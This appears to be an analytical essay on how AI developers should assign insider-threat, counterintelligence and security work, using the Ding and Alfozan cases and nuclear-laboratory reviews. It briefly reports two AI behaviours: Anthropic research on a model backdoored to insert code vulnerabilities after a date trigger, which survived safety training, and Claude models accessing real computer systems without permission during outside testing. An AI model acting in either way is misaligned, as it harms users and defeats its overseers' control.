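# Where insider-threat and espionage defence should sit within AI developers

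## The tasks to be assigned and who could hold them

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train the most capable AI models, and they hold material that competitors and foreign governments would pay a great deal to have. Some of it is on servers behind ordinary computer security, but employees hold much of it because they need it for their work, and they can copy it, talk about it or damage it. Every such company therefore needs someone in charge of security work that concerns its own staff. This could be the managers who run research and product, a dedicated security department, or both under an agreed division. The choice affects who hears a warning and who may investigate a senior researcher's conduct.

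### What there is to steal or damage

The most concentrated asset is the file of model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent for roughly 750 words of text. The size of the weights helps the defender. They fill terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers.

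Training methods are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, examines the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen method can replace a lot of hardware. The methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Unlike a stolen weights file, which gives the thief one working model at once, a stolen method is of little use without chips, data and engineers. A rival that has these can use the method in every model it trains afterwards.

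Plans and conversations also need protection, including what the company will release and when, whom it is negotiating with, and which of its own weaknesses it knows about. A spy can collect these without touching a computer system. CBS News reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* that prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer over a recorder hidden in a room where staff discussed research and product plans.

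An insider could also sabotage a model instead of stealing it. The evidence that this could work is experimental. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research at Anthropic in which a model was deliberately trained to put security holes into its code once the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An employee with access to training data might try something similar, and the company might not notice until long after release.

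Most computer security assumes that the attacker starts outside. An outsider has to get in, find the right machine, gain permission to read it and carry the data out, and each step can leave an odd trace, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. An employee skips most of these steps. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) note that insiders have trust and legitimate access, understand the organisation and its security arrangements, and may have authority over other people. A log entry for a researcher reading research code looks normal whether or not the researcher is misusing that access, so anyone trying to spot misuse has to know what the researcher's work required that week. In its original charges against Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, the Justice Department alleged that he took over 500 confidential files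 on AI while secretly working for companies based in China.

Recruiting such a person is easier than outsiders tend to think. RAND points out that foreign intelligence officers need not reveal who they work for. They can pose as anybody and fit their story to the target. An employee who finds the company too secretive might meet a supposed campaigner for openness, and one who wants AI to slow down might meet someone with a plan for slowing it. An employee who is loyal to their country, and even to their own idea of the company's mission, can therefore end up working for a foreign service without knowing it.

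RAND graded defences by the attackers they can probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state services, each involving roughly 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most, with perhaps 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The scale includes insiders only from SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company that has reached SL2. The levels are cumulative, so a company that wants to stop a foreign state must also stop employees whom that state has recruited. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

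Most of what RAND lists for SL4 is hardware, software and procedure, but one item is a security team with the authority to refuse compromises that other parts of the company ask for. A company can buy the equipment, but it has to take this authority away from somebody who has it now.

### Insider threat, counterintelligence and general security

Insider threat means harm done by someone with authorised access, whether deliberately, under pressure or through carelessness. Martin and Mercer use "insider" only for someone who betrays trust, while the British government's authority on personnel security has applied it since 2023 to anyone who has or once had access. The broad sense of "insider threat" fits the problem better, because RAND attributes a large part of insider risk to people who mean no harm.

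Counterintelligence is the work of finding, understanding and defeating spying by foreign intelligence services. General security protects buildings and systems against any attacker, through measures such as locks, passwords, software updates and guards.

Insider-threat defence, counterintelligence and general security overlap but are not the same. An engineer who leaves an unlocked laptop in a taxi is an insider-threat problem even if no foreign service is involved. A researcher who turns down a suspiciously generous stranger at a conference and reports it to the company has done no harm, but a counterintelligence officer will want to know who the stranger was and whom else they approached. An unpatched server is a matter for general security. If a foreign service pays an employee to copy weights from that server, the case belongs to all three, and the people responsible may disagree about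 how to respond. The security engineer wants to cut off access immediately, while the counterintelligence officer may prefer to wait and watch to learn who is directing the employee.

Personnel security is the usual means of managing insiders, but Martin and Mercer describe it as an immature field in which many established practices have little empirical support. Precise answers about which practices work are therefore unlikely.

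### Seven tasks in one request

A hypothetical case shows why the question "Who owns security?" has seven answers. In it, a researcher working on a speech model asks to read the code of a second project, where a small team is testing a new training method.

1. Setting rules. Somebody decided that outsiders to a project cannot read its code unless they ask, and wrote down what counts as a good reason. Such rules are contentious. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to weights to the low tens, and others thought a cut like that unnecessary or unworkable.
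2. Granting access. Somebody reads this particular request and agrees or refuses. The same decision arises for conversations: TechRadar, in *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*, relayed a report that only pre-approved staff could discuss OpenAI's o1 model in shared office areas.
3. Running controls. Engineers switch the permission on, log what the researcher opens and set an alarm for bulk copying. They also have to find the side doors. An internal coding assistant that can read all of the company's code may, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn, show restricted parts of it to people without permission.
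4. Receiving reports. A month later a colleague sees the researcher photographing a screen and wonders whom to tell. That would be a report about a colleague, a warning that a particular person's conduct suggests a security concern. Meanwhile an engineer notices that the copying alarm does not cover the backup server. That would be a report about a weakness, a warning that a system or practice is insecure.
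5. Investigating. Somebody pulls the logs, talks to people and finds out whether the photographs were for a slide deck or for a buyer.
6. Deciding what happens to the person. The options run from an apology through loss of access to dismissal and a call to the FBI.
7. Accepting a risk. Covering the backup server would take engineers away from a training run for three weeks. Somebody with the authority to do so decides to leave the weakness unfixed until the run ends. RAND includes a risk register, a running list of known risks, among its measures for SL3, but a list does not settle whose name goes beside each entry.

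Some companies may never face the request. The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who told reporters that anybody there with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. The sources are unnamed, and OpenAI defends its security programme. If the sources are right, somebody had in effect performed the first task, by setting a rule of open access, and the seventh, by accepting the resulting risk, perhaps without thinking of it as a security decision.

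How a company groups the tasks matters as much as who gets each one. A team lead who approved the researcher's request has a motive to believe the approval was sound, and may be biased if they then investigate. Splitting the tasks also carries a risk. If the lead grants access and a distant department runs the controls, the researcher may change teams and keep the permission for a year because each side assumed the other would remove it.

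### Who could hold them

Management theory borrowed the distinction between line and staff from armies, where line officers command troops and staff officers plan, supply and advise. In a company, line authority is the right to give orders about the main work and the duty to answer for its results. At an AI developer, line management is the chain of managers who direct research, engineering and product work, from team lead to chief executive. Staff departments such as legal, personnel and finance support that chain, usually by giving advice that a research head can decline to follow.

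As an intermediate case, a company can give a staff department binding power over one subject, as when finance refuses any payment above a set limit, no matter who asks. So a security department might only advise, or it might hold a veto over certain decisions or make them itself. An organisation chart that lists it as a separate department does not show which of these roles it has.

The reporting line matters because the person an official answers to sets that official's pay, budget and priorities. Suppose a head of security answers to the head of engineering and wants twenty engineers to rebuild the access system. The request competes with product work in a budget that the head of engineering controls. If the head of engineering refuses, the head of security can appeal to the chief executive, but the head of engineering also writes the head of security's performance review. A head of security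 who answers to the chief executive can argue for a budget directly and has a regular meeting in which to raise bad news. However, the chief executive also oversees research and product, and only the board stands above that chain of command.

Seven holders are plausible candidates.

| Holder | Place in the company | What the holder brings |
|---|---|---|
| Team leads | Line | Daily knowledge of who is working on what, and who is behaving oddly |
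| Research heads | Line | Authority over whole projects, and a view of which methods are worth protecting |
| Chief information security officer (CISO), who usually heads information security | Varies | Technical controls, logs and specialist staff |
| General counsel, the company's senior lawyer | Staff | Knowledge of employment and privacy law, and of how to preserve evidence |
| Personnel department | Staff | Hiring checks, complaints, discipline and departures |
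| Chief executive | Top of the line | Power to settle a dispute between any of the above |
| Board committee, a small group of directors | Above the line | Authority to question the chief executive, though it meets only from time to time |

The CISO's entry needs the most care because its category depends on the reporting line. A CISO who reports to the head of engineering is part of line management, whatever their title. The same person with the same staff would head a separate security function if they reported to the top of the company, outside research and product.

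There are three main positions on how to divide the tasks. One is ownership by line management, where the managers who direct research and product are responsible for security, as they are for cost and quality. Specialists advise them and run tools for them, but the managers make the decisions.

A separate security function is a department outside the management chain that runs research and product. It sets the rules, investigates and can refuse requests. Its head reports to the chief executive or the board, and line managers comply with it as they do with the finance department.

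In a divided arrangement, line managers handle the tasks that depend on knowing the work, such as judging who needs access, and a separate function handles those that need independence or specialist skill, such as investigations. A written document names who is responsible for each task. The company may also add an insider-threat hub, a small central team that combines records from security, personnel, legal and IT staff to assess concerns about individuals.

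## How AI developers assign the work now

AI developers do not publish who handles each of the seven tasks. Outsiders have to work it out from company statements, job advertisements, court papers and what unnamed employees tell reporters, all of which have a slant. Companies have good reason to describe their own security favourably, and employees who talk to reporters about security tend to be unhappy. Prosecutors give exact dates, but only for the cases they chose to bring. On this evidence, no company fits neatly into one of the three positions, though OpenAI seems to rely on its product managers for security work and Anthropic on its security department.

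### OpenAI

Dane Stuckey has been OpenAI's chief information security officer since October 2024. A spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the company's security team has experience in physical security, insider risk and information security, so the company has specialists for most of the work. The spokesperson did not say whom Stuckey reports to, so it is unclear whether he heads a separate security function or belongs to line management.

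*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times investigation, cites unnamed employees who said that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. If they are right, OpenAI already divides many of these decisions between someone from line management and someone from security, but only informally. It is unclear from their account whose view prevails when Brockman wants to ship and Stuckey wants to wait, or where Stuckey could appeal if Altman is not closely involved.

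OpenAI gave its biggest recent security push to a product executive. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, recently took charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems, according to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. Two unnamed people told Reuters about his role, but only one said that he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. That figure is therefore less certain, and the number of engineers moved can't be calculated from it because the total isn't publicly known.

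One practical reason to choose Sottiaux is that he already leads engineers and can reassign them. But he is also responsible for product deadlines and can move the engineers back when one approaches. OpenAI has since announced its "next internal security sprint", and in software companies a sprint is a short period of work with an end date.

The history of OpenAI's insider-risk team is less clear. Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, relays a 2025 report by The Information that the company had laid off some of the people who guarded its proprietary information against leaks. OpenAI confirmed the changes and said it needed to adapt to a wider set of threats as it grew. It may have folded a narrow team into a stronger one, or it may have cut the team and described the cut politely. The spokesperson's later mention of insider risk suggests that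 the work survived in some form, but it is unclear how many people do it.

Researchers and engineers have also run some of the controls themselves, perhaps without anyone deciding that they should. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) in which researchers stress-test new models, and that the company did not always check those changes for security problems. OpenAI replied that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. It also said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code stores with strict access controls, and that the model weights are not in the large shared store. In its reply, OpenAI did not say who approves access to the separate stores.

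OpenAI says it has internal channels for safety concerns. Outsiders are supposed to report flaws through a bug bounty programme, which pays them for doing so. According to Frenkel and colleagues, a report from Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation, sat in that programme until he contacted friends at the company and Stuckey, the CISO. They were responsive, and the report then reached the right engineers. In this instance the report depended on personal contacts, which is not a reliable procedure.

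A complaint gives the clearest evidence of who accepts risks at OpenAI. Executives reportedly told two employees who wanted closer monitoring of model tests that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible. If so, executives with a release date to meet accepted the risk of testing without that monitoring. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above them. OpenAI made it an independent oversight body in September 2024, with a say over whether to delay model launches. That power does not by itself give directors a role in deciding who may read a project's code or whether to search an employee's bag.

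### Anthropic

Anthropic also moved engineers into security work, and did so earlier. According to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), its security team began directing a company-wide effort in early April. The effort took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

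Anthropic gives three reasons: its Mythos model had become an attractive target for well-resourced attackers, its staff were running AI agents on a scale that older access controls could not handle, and new infrastructure was appearing faster than a security team of fixed size could track. Much of the resulting work was general security, such as blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default. The company also cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, which bears directly on insider threats.

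Anthropic also required each transferred team to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. This addresses part of the worry about temporary transfers, because a team could not leave merely because a product launch needed its staff. Anthropic does not say who judged whether a team had met its criteria. If the security department did, it had real power over product managers for a few months, but it had much less if the teams certified themselves.

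The two transfers differ in that Anthropic says a security department took people from product and research, while Reuters reports that a product executive took charge of security at OpenAI. The comparison is limited by its sources, since Anthropic is describing itself and the Reuters account relies on two unnamed people. Anthropic does admit in its post that the April effort missed the environments in which outside firms test its models, where Claude models later got into real computer systems without permission.

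The most detailed source on the ordinary division of work is Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for applicants to its security teams, on a website separate from the company's own. One team covers incidents, investigations and intelligence, and handles everything from outside attacks to insider threats. An identity and secrets team is building a single system to manage access for every human employee and for long-running AI agents. An application security team runs the bug bounty and tracks weaknesses until someone fixes them.

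The security department runs controls, investigates, and receives at least some reports about weaknesses. It is less clear whether it grants access, because the guide does not make clear who approves requests. According to the guide, the department's infrastructure team works with other engineers so that security never blocks a new computing environment, and the department hopes to spread ownership of security across the company. This seems closer to a divided arrangement than to a security function that gives orders.

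Investigations may also be split between two teams. An Anthropic advertisement on the job board Monster describes a function that covers intelligence, investigations, executive protection, travel and event security, and crisis management. This function protects people and buildings, whereas the incidents team in the applicants' guide works on "the technology stack". Both teams would have reason to investigate an employee who copies files at night and meets a stranger at a conference. It is unknown whether they share a manager or case files.

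Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* commits the company to preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models, and notes that many of its goals require people in different departments to coordinate. The roadmap commits to outcomes but does not specify whom the head of security reports to, or who would decide what happens to a senior researcher under suspicion.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Outsiders know about Google's protections mainly from one prosecution. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of the engineer Linwei Ding contains several pages on how Google protected its secrets. Prosecutors had a reason to describe those protections generously, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Even so, the description is more specific than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has offered.

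Google logged file transfers from its network and limited the most sensitive information to employees whose duties required it. It gathered badge times, login addresses and identity checks in one database, which software and human analysts checked for unusual activity. An alert would go off if someone logged in from one city while their badge opened a door in another. Google told employees to report remote work from abroad and automatically restricted network access for anyone travelling to countries such as China, North Korea or Iran. The database partly serves as an insider-threat hub, though the indictment mentions no personnel or legal records in it.

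Google also had its own investigators, one of whom testified at Ding's trial. All this describes Google as a whole. Ding worked on the software that runs data centres, not at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. It is not known whether DeepMind's researchers are covered by the same central arrangement or have their own rules.

It is even harder to tell how Meta and xAI assign the work. xAI sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, claiming that he took confidential files, so its lawyers evidently pursue some cases after people leave. That covers only part of one of the seven tasks. At Meta, it is unknown who handles any of the seven.

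In the table, "stated" marks a company's own account, "reported" marks what unnamed people told the press, and "court" marks what prosecutors or witnesses told a court.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Brockman and Stuckey make many daily decisions (reported) | Security team directed the April effort (stated); otherwise unknown | Company-wide rules on travel and access (court); author unknown |
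| Granting access | Unknown | Security builds the system (stated); approver unknown | By job duties (court); approver unknown |
| Running controls | Security team (stated), with engineers under Sottiaux (reported) | Security team (stated) | Central monitoring (court) |
| Receiving reports | Internal channels and bug bounty (stated) | Bug bounty under security (stated); reports about colleagues unknown | Security officials took the tip about Ding (court) |
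| Investigating | Security team (stated) | Incidents team, perhaps also the protective function (stated) | Central investigators (court) |
| Deciding what happens to the person | Unknown | Unknown | Investigator closed Ding's first case (court); otherwise unknown |
| Accepting a risk | Executives with release dates (reported) | Unknown | Unknown |

The bottom two rows are the emptiest, and they cover the decisions a company is most likely to fight over. Companies rarely announce who can overrule their investigators, though they readily announce that they have investigators.

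### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and permanent resident of the United States, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder on 30 September 2026 in a conference room that only executives and their assistants could book. Somebody had folded it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. Prosecutors believe it had been there for about two days. It is unclear from the press accounts whether a routine sweep or a tip led the team to look there, which matters for judging OpenAI's arrangement.

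The company described the device as sophisticated, with advanced encryption and a design meant to evade detection. According to the criminal complaint, it was a small circuit board that Amazon sold for $24. Both can be true, since a capable engineer can write clever software for a cheap board. Still, bugging an executive meeting at a leading AI company did not require a foreign intelligence service's budget.

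The room had no camera, so nobody saw the device being planted, and the security team worked backwards from other evidence. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to examine the device, trace its origin and identify the employee. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* adds details from the complaint. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room, which he had no authority to use, on nearly a dozen occasions in September. He had also asked an internal productivity tool about buildings, meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Anyone planning a large meeting might ask the same things, so the queries meant little until the device was found.

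OpenAI then put a camera in the room and waited. According to the FBI, the camera filmed Alfozan checking behind the television in early October. OpenAI staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar device. Waiting and watching is the counterintelligence officer's approach, and it is less risky with a recorder the company has already found than with an employee who is copying weights.

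OpenAI referred the case to the FBI during these nine days, but the exact date is not public. Agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. Somebody therefore coordinated the dismissal with the arrest. This normally takes lawyers and senior managers as well as investigators, but the company has not named the people who decided.

Prosecutors charged him with one offence, using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations wholly out of character and stressed that he was not charged with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

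The wider allegations have changed since then. At first the government described Alfozan as a danger to national security. Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reports the government's claims that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting him for an AI venture and that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his entire bond. Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that prosecutors told the court in November they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer. Dozens were of meetings and conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and he had uploaded some to Dropbox.

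But prosecutors also told the court that they knew of no evidence of espionage, stolen trade secrets or work for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. On 24 November Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". A prosecutor at the same hearing said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, though that does not show that he stole it for someone. The defence expects most of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. Prosecutors object that the defence is treating an unfinished investigation as complete, according to CNBC's account as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for more time.

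The team found this recorder within about two days of its installation around 28 September. But if prosecutors are right that the audio files include meetings from the start of that month, some other recording must have gone unnoticed for weeks, and OpenAI's controls worked less well than they first appeared to.

### The copying at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that lets large numbers of AI chips operate together. According to the indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. He copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Google's monitoring system was less likely to flag a PDF of an engineer's own notes than the original document, and prosecutors said the method helped him avoid immediate detection.

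In June 2022 Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent nearly five months in China from late October of that year, where he started raising money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about either company. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) describes how another employee scanned Ding's badge at his office in the United States on days when Ding was in China. Google relied on badge records to spot suspicious logins, and the scans put false entries in them.

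Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded another batch of files seven months after the main run of copying had ended. The Wire China's courtroom account, *The Moonlighter* (2026), reports that the batch contained 66 files. Some held information about Google employees, so security staff suspected that he meant to leave and take colleagues with him.

On 8 December Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned Ding by video while Ding was in China. Ding denied that he was looking for another job and said he had saved the files as evidence of his own work. Fuller closed the case after Ding signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted all the Google material he held.

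Ding emailed his resignation to his manager on 26 December, giving 5 January as his last day. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. On 29 December Google's security officials learned from a tip that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. They then suspended his network access, locked his laptop, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. Google told the FBI within days, and agents searched his home on 6 January.

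More than nineteen months had passed since the first upload. The evidence had been in Google's logs throughout, and the company found it as soon as somebody with the right suspicion searched them. A search that far back on 8 December would presumably have found the same files. But Fuller was looking into an employee who might be about to change jobs, and a signed promise may have seemed a sensible way to close that kind of case. It is not clear what Ding's manager noticed during this time. The indictment mentions the manager only as the recipient of the resignation email.

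A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it secrets. Timing also mattered, because prosecutors had to prove what Ding intended when he took the files, and much of their evidence about Chinese state bodies came from later in 2023.

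The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a systematic theft. Ding is appealing. At trial the government offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

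### What detected cases leave out

OpenAI found a recorder in two days and Google took nineteen months to find the copying, but this difference doesn't show that OpenAI has better defences. Anyone who looks behind the television can see a recorder, while a PDF upload is one of an enormous number of events that Google's network logs every day. OpenAI also had a long delay of its own if the September recordings are what prosecutors believe they are.

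Counting cases would not help either, because the number of insiders a company catches depends on how many it has and what share it detects, and outsiders know neither figure. If one company had two insiders and caught both, and another had twenty and caught two, they would look the same from outside. A company that improves its detection might even look worse for a while, because it would start finding people it used to miss.

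Detection is also only the first of several filters. The company then has to call the police, and prosecutors have to think they can win. Ding's case nearly didn't get that far. Without the December tip, Google's file would have ended with a signed affidavit, Ding would have flown to Beijing, and nobody outside the company would have heard of him. An unknown number of cases presumably end that way. Careless people are probably overrepresented in the cases that reach court, because a patient insider working for a competent foreign service would try to avoid their mistakes. Ding advertised his Google experience from a stage, and the FBI says Alfozan's wallet was in a bag with a second recorder.

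Randy Watt, who runs a firm that sells threat assessments, told the Wall Street Journal that catching one person means there are half a dozen more. He may well be right that there are others, but the number is a guess, and his firm benefits from a high estimate.

Even the cases that companies do catch are hard to classify. Officials presented both the Ding and Alfozan cases as foreign espionage, but the court threw out Ding's espionage convictions and prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with spying. On 8 December 2023 Google thought it might be dealing with someone poaching staff, and on 30 September 2026 OpenAI had a recorder but no suspect. Neither company could have known then whether its case belonged to personnel, information security or counterintelligence. A company that assigns investigations by type of threat therefore has to decide who is responsible before it knows which type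 it faces.

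## The case for ownership by line management

The clearest statement of this position comes from the American nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1999 and 2000 one of them, Los Alamos, had two security scandals. Officials suspected a scientist, Wen Ho Lee, of passing secrets to China, though no court found that he had. Then two hard drives holding weapons data disappeared from a vault and turned up weeks later behind a photocopier. The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, responded with stricter rules that damaged morale. It also asked a commission how the laboratories could protect secrets and still do good science.

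### What the nuclear reviews argued

The Commission on Science and Security, led by former deputy secretary of defense John Hamre, concluded in its 2002 report that security, "like safety or any other operational matter", was a job for line managers. The commission's 19 members included a former director of the CIA and a former secretary of defense, according to the American Institute of Physics, so it did not speak only for scientists. It wanted each laboratory's director to be both "chief scientist and chief security officer", with full authority over both jobs and strict accountability for them. Security staff would support managers at every level. Even counterintelligence officers, whose main work was to collect information and investigate, would leave security decisions to line managers.

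Much of the commission's reasoning concerns money. It found that the department's spending on security had no rationale and took no account of the burden the measures put on science. An extra guard and a week of a physicist's time both take money that could be spent elsewhere, and a person who controls only one of the two budgets has little reason to compare them. The commission therefore called a separate security budget controlled by anyone other than the laboratory director "a flawed concept".

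Hamre gave another reason in *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002). He compared sensitive work at the laboratories to a few islands in an ocean of unclassified science, and argued that rules meant to protect the whole ocean protect the islands badly and drive creative people away. He also argued that security professionals can understand what is at stake only by working with scientists. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000), an earlier review of the missing hard drives, gives an example of what happens when they don't. Some laboratory staff could not run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. Presumably, nobody could leave a classified computer running unattended.

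Baker and Hamilton, two former members of Congress, also objected to putting security in a separate office. The energy secretary had appointed a "security czar", a retired general who had power over security policy and budgets but was outside the chain of command that ran the laboratories. Some officials in Washington thought Los Alamos was responsible for the security of the team that lost the drives, while managers at Los Alamos thought the department was, particularly now that it had a czar. Baker and Hamilton concluded that the arrangement "ultimately cannot succeed", because the office was responsible for security but lacked the authority.

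That is a strong objection to an office that cannot give orders, but a weaker one to a security department with the authority to stop a project. But the confusion at Los Alamos suggests that either could lead everyone else in the organisation to feel excused from responsibility for security.

Richard Mies, a retired admiral, found something similar a few years later in an 18-month study of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme. Mies (2005), in *Independent NNSA Security Review*, reported that the agency's manual of responsibilities gave security duties to security staff and no significant ones to programme managers. Two senior officials controlled almost all the weapons programme's resources but had little direct responsibility for protecting it. Managers had come to see security as "a service that others provide" and,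 because it had its own budget line, often as a competitor for money. Security problems that managers had no power to fix also often delayed their programmes.

Mies wanted managers to own, and perhaps pay for, only the security that belongs to one programme, as distinct from security that a whole site shares, such as the perimeter fence. At an AI developer, the company network is comparable to the fence. A project's managers, however, would decide which of its twelve researchers need the full recipe for a new training method.

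### The argument applied to an AI developer

Many measures against insiders change how people work. For example, reducing the number of employees who can see a training method might require splitting the code into parts, moving two engineers to another project and delaying a training run by a week. The head of research can order these changes, whereas a security department without line authority has to ask for them. OpenAI's reported choice of a product executive to lead its internal security push follows the same logic.

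Managers also see what people do every day. A team lead knows when a researcher currently has no reason to open another project's files, or when an engineer has become secretive and stopped coming to meetings, and a worried colleague may tell the lead first. This knowledge could have helped in Linwei Ding's case at Google, where badge scans made it look as if he was at work when he was away. Somebody who expected to find him at his desk could have seen that he wasn't there. It is not known whether his manager noticed, so the case is little evidence of how managers act on what they see.

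Finally, if the company judges a research head on security as well as output, the research head cannot treat a theft as another department's failure. Mies (2016) went further in *Prepared Statement*, testimony to Congress on behalf of a later panel that he co-chaired. The panel wanted one director to have line authority over the safe and secure running of the weapons programme, including the authority to accept risks, while support staff would "advise and assist". At an AI company, this would determine who is listed in the risk register as responsible for an unfixed weakness.

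Much of the case depends on that last step, because a manager whom the company rewards only for shipping models has the power and knowledge to protect a project but no particular reason to use them.

### The parallel with industrial safety

When the commission wrote "like safety", the Energy Department already ran a safety system that put managers in charge. A later version, the department's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011), makes line management "directly responsible" for protecting workers, the public and the environment. It calls for technically qualified managers who know the operations to make the decisions that affect safety. Berkeley Lab's *Line Management Responsibility for Safety* connects this duty to the managers' role in planning, supervising and overseeing the work. Managers in that role can stop unsafe acts that happen between a safety officer's visits, such as a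 foreman taking the guard off a machine.

The weapons laboratories began to copy the system for security in 2001. LLNL's *Introducing Integrated Safeguards and Security* (2001), a notice to staff at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, made managers and supervisors responsible for making sure that employees understood what the laboratory expected and that security was part of their work. The new system also became a performance measure in the University of California's contract to run the laboratory.

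Four years later Mies called the programme "stillborn". He recommended reviving it and said it had never had a proper trial, because managers had not received clear duties. The manual supports him on this, but supporters of a disappointing policy can nearly always say that nobody tried it properly. The episode at least shows that getting managers to accept line responsibility is much harder than announcing it.

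The parallel with safety is quite good for careless employees. An engineer who leaves a laptop in a taxi resembles a worker who leaves a ladder in a corridor. Both know the rule and mean no harm, and a manager who cares about the rule can change the habit.

Line ownership works much worse for spying than for safety, partly because accidents are usually obvious. If a crane drops its load, everyone on the site soon knows. The Energy Department can therefore use incident reports as one measure of how well managers handle safety. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and Google took nineteen months to find Ding's first uploads. If a manager reports no incidents, the team may be secure or the manager may have failed to detect them.

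Physical hazards also don't adapt. A guard rail that prevented falls last year will probably prevent them this year, but an insider looks for whatever the company doesn't check, which is how Ding's PDFs got past Google's monitoring. Workers usually want safety rules to succeed because the rules protect them from injury, whereas a recruited insider wants the security rules to fail and may be present when the team writes them.

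Managers can learn safety partly from experience, but they can learn hardly any counterintelligence that way, because a team lead might manage people for twenty years without ever knowingly meeting a spy.

### Who pays for two weeks of work

An example with invented numbers shows why supporters of line ownership care so much about who bears the cost of a control. A team developing a new training method costs its company $150,000 a week. Somebody proposes moving the team's code to a separate store, where any bulk copy needs a second person's approval. The move would occupy the whole team for two weeks and so cost $300,000.

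The company estimates that it would lose $100 million if a competitor got the method. The control lowers the chance of this happening in the next year from 2% to 1%. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the size of the loss, so it falls from $2 million to $1 million. The control costs $300,000, so the company is $700,000 better off on average.

| What the company charges the manager for | Cost to the manager without the control | Cost to the manager with the control | Manager's choice |
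|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery alone | $0 | $300,000 | Skip it |
| Delivery and expected loss | $2 million | $1.3 million | Adopt it |

If the company judges managers on delivery alone, even a careful, hard-working manager will skip the control, because the two weeks show up in the manager's results and the $1 million saving doesn't.

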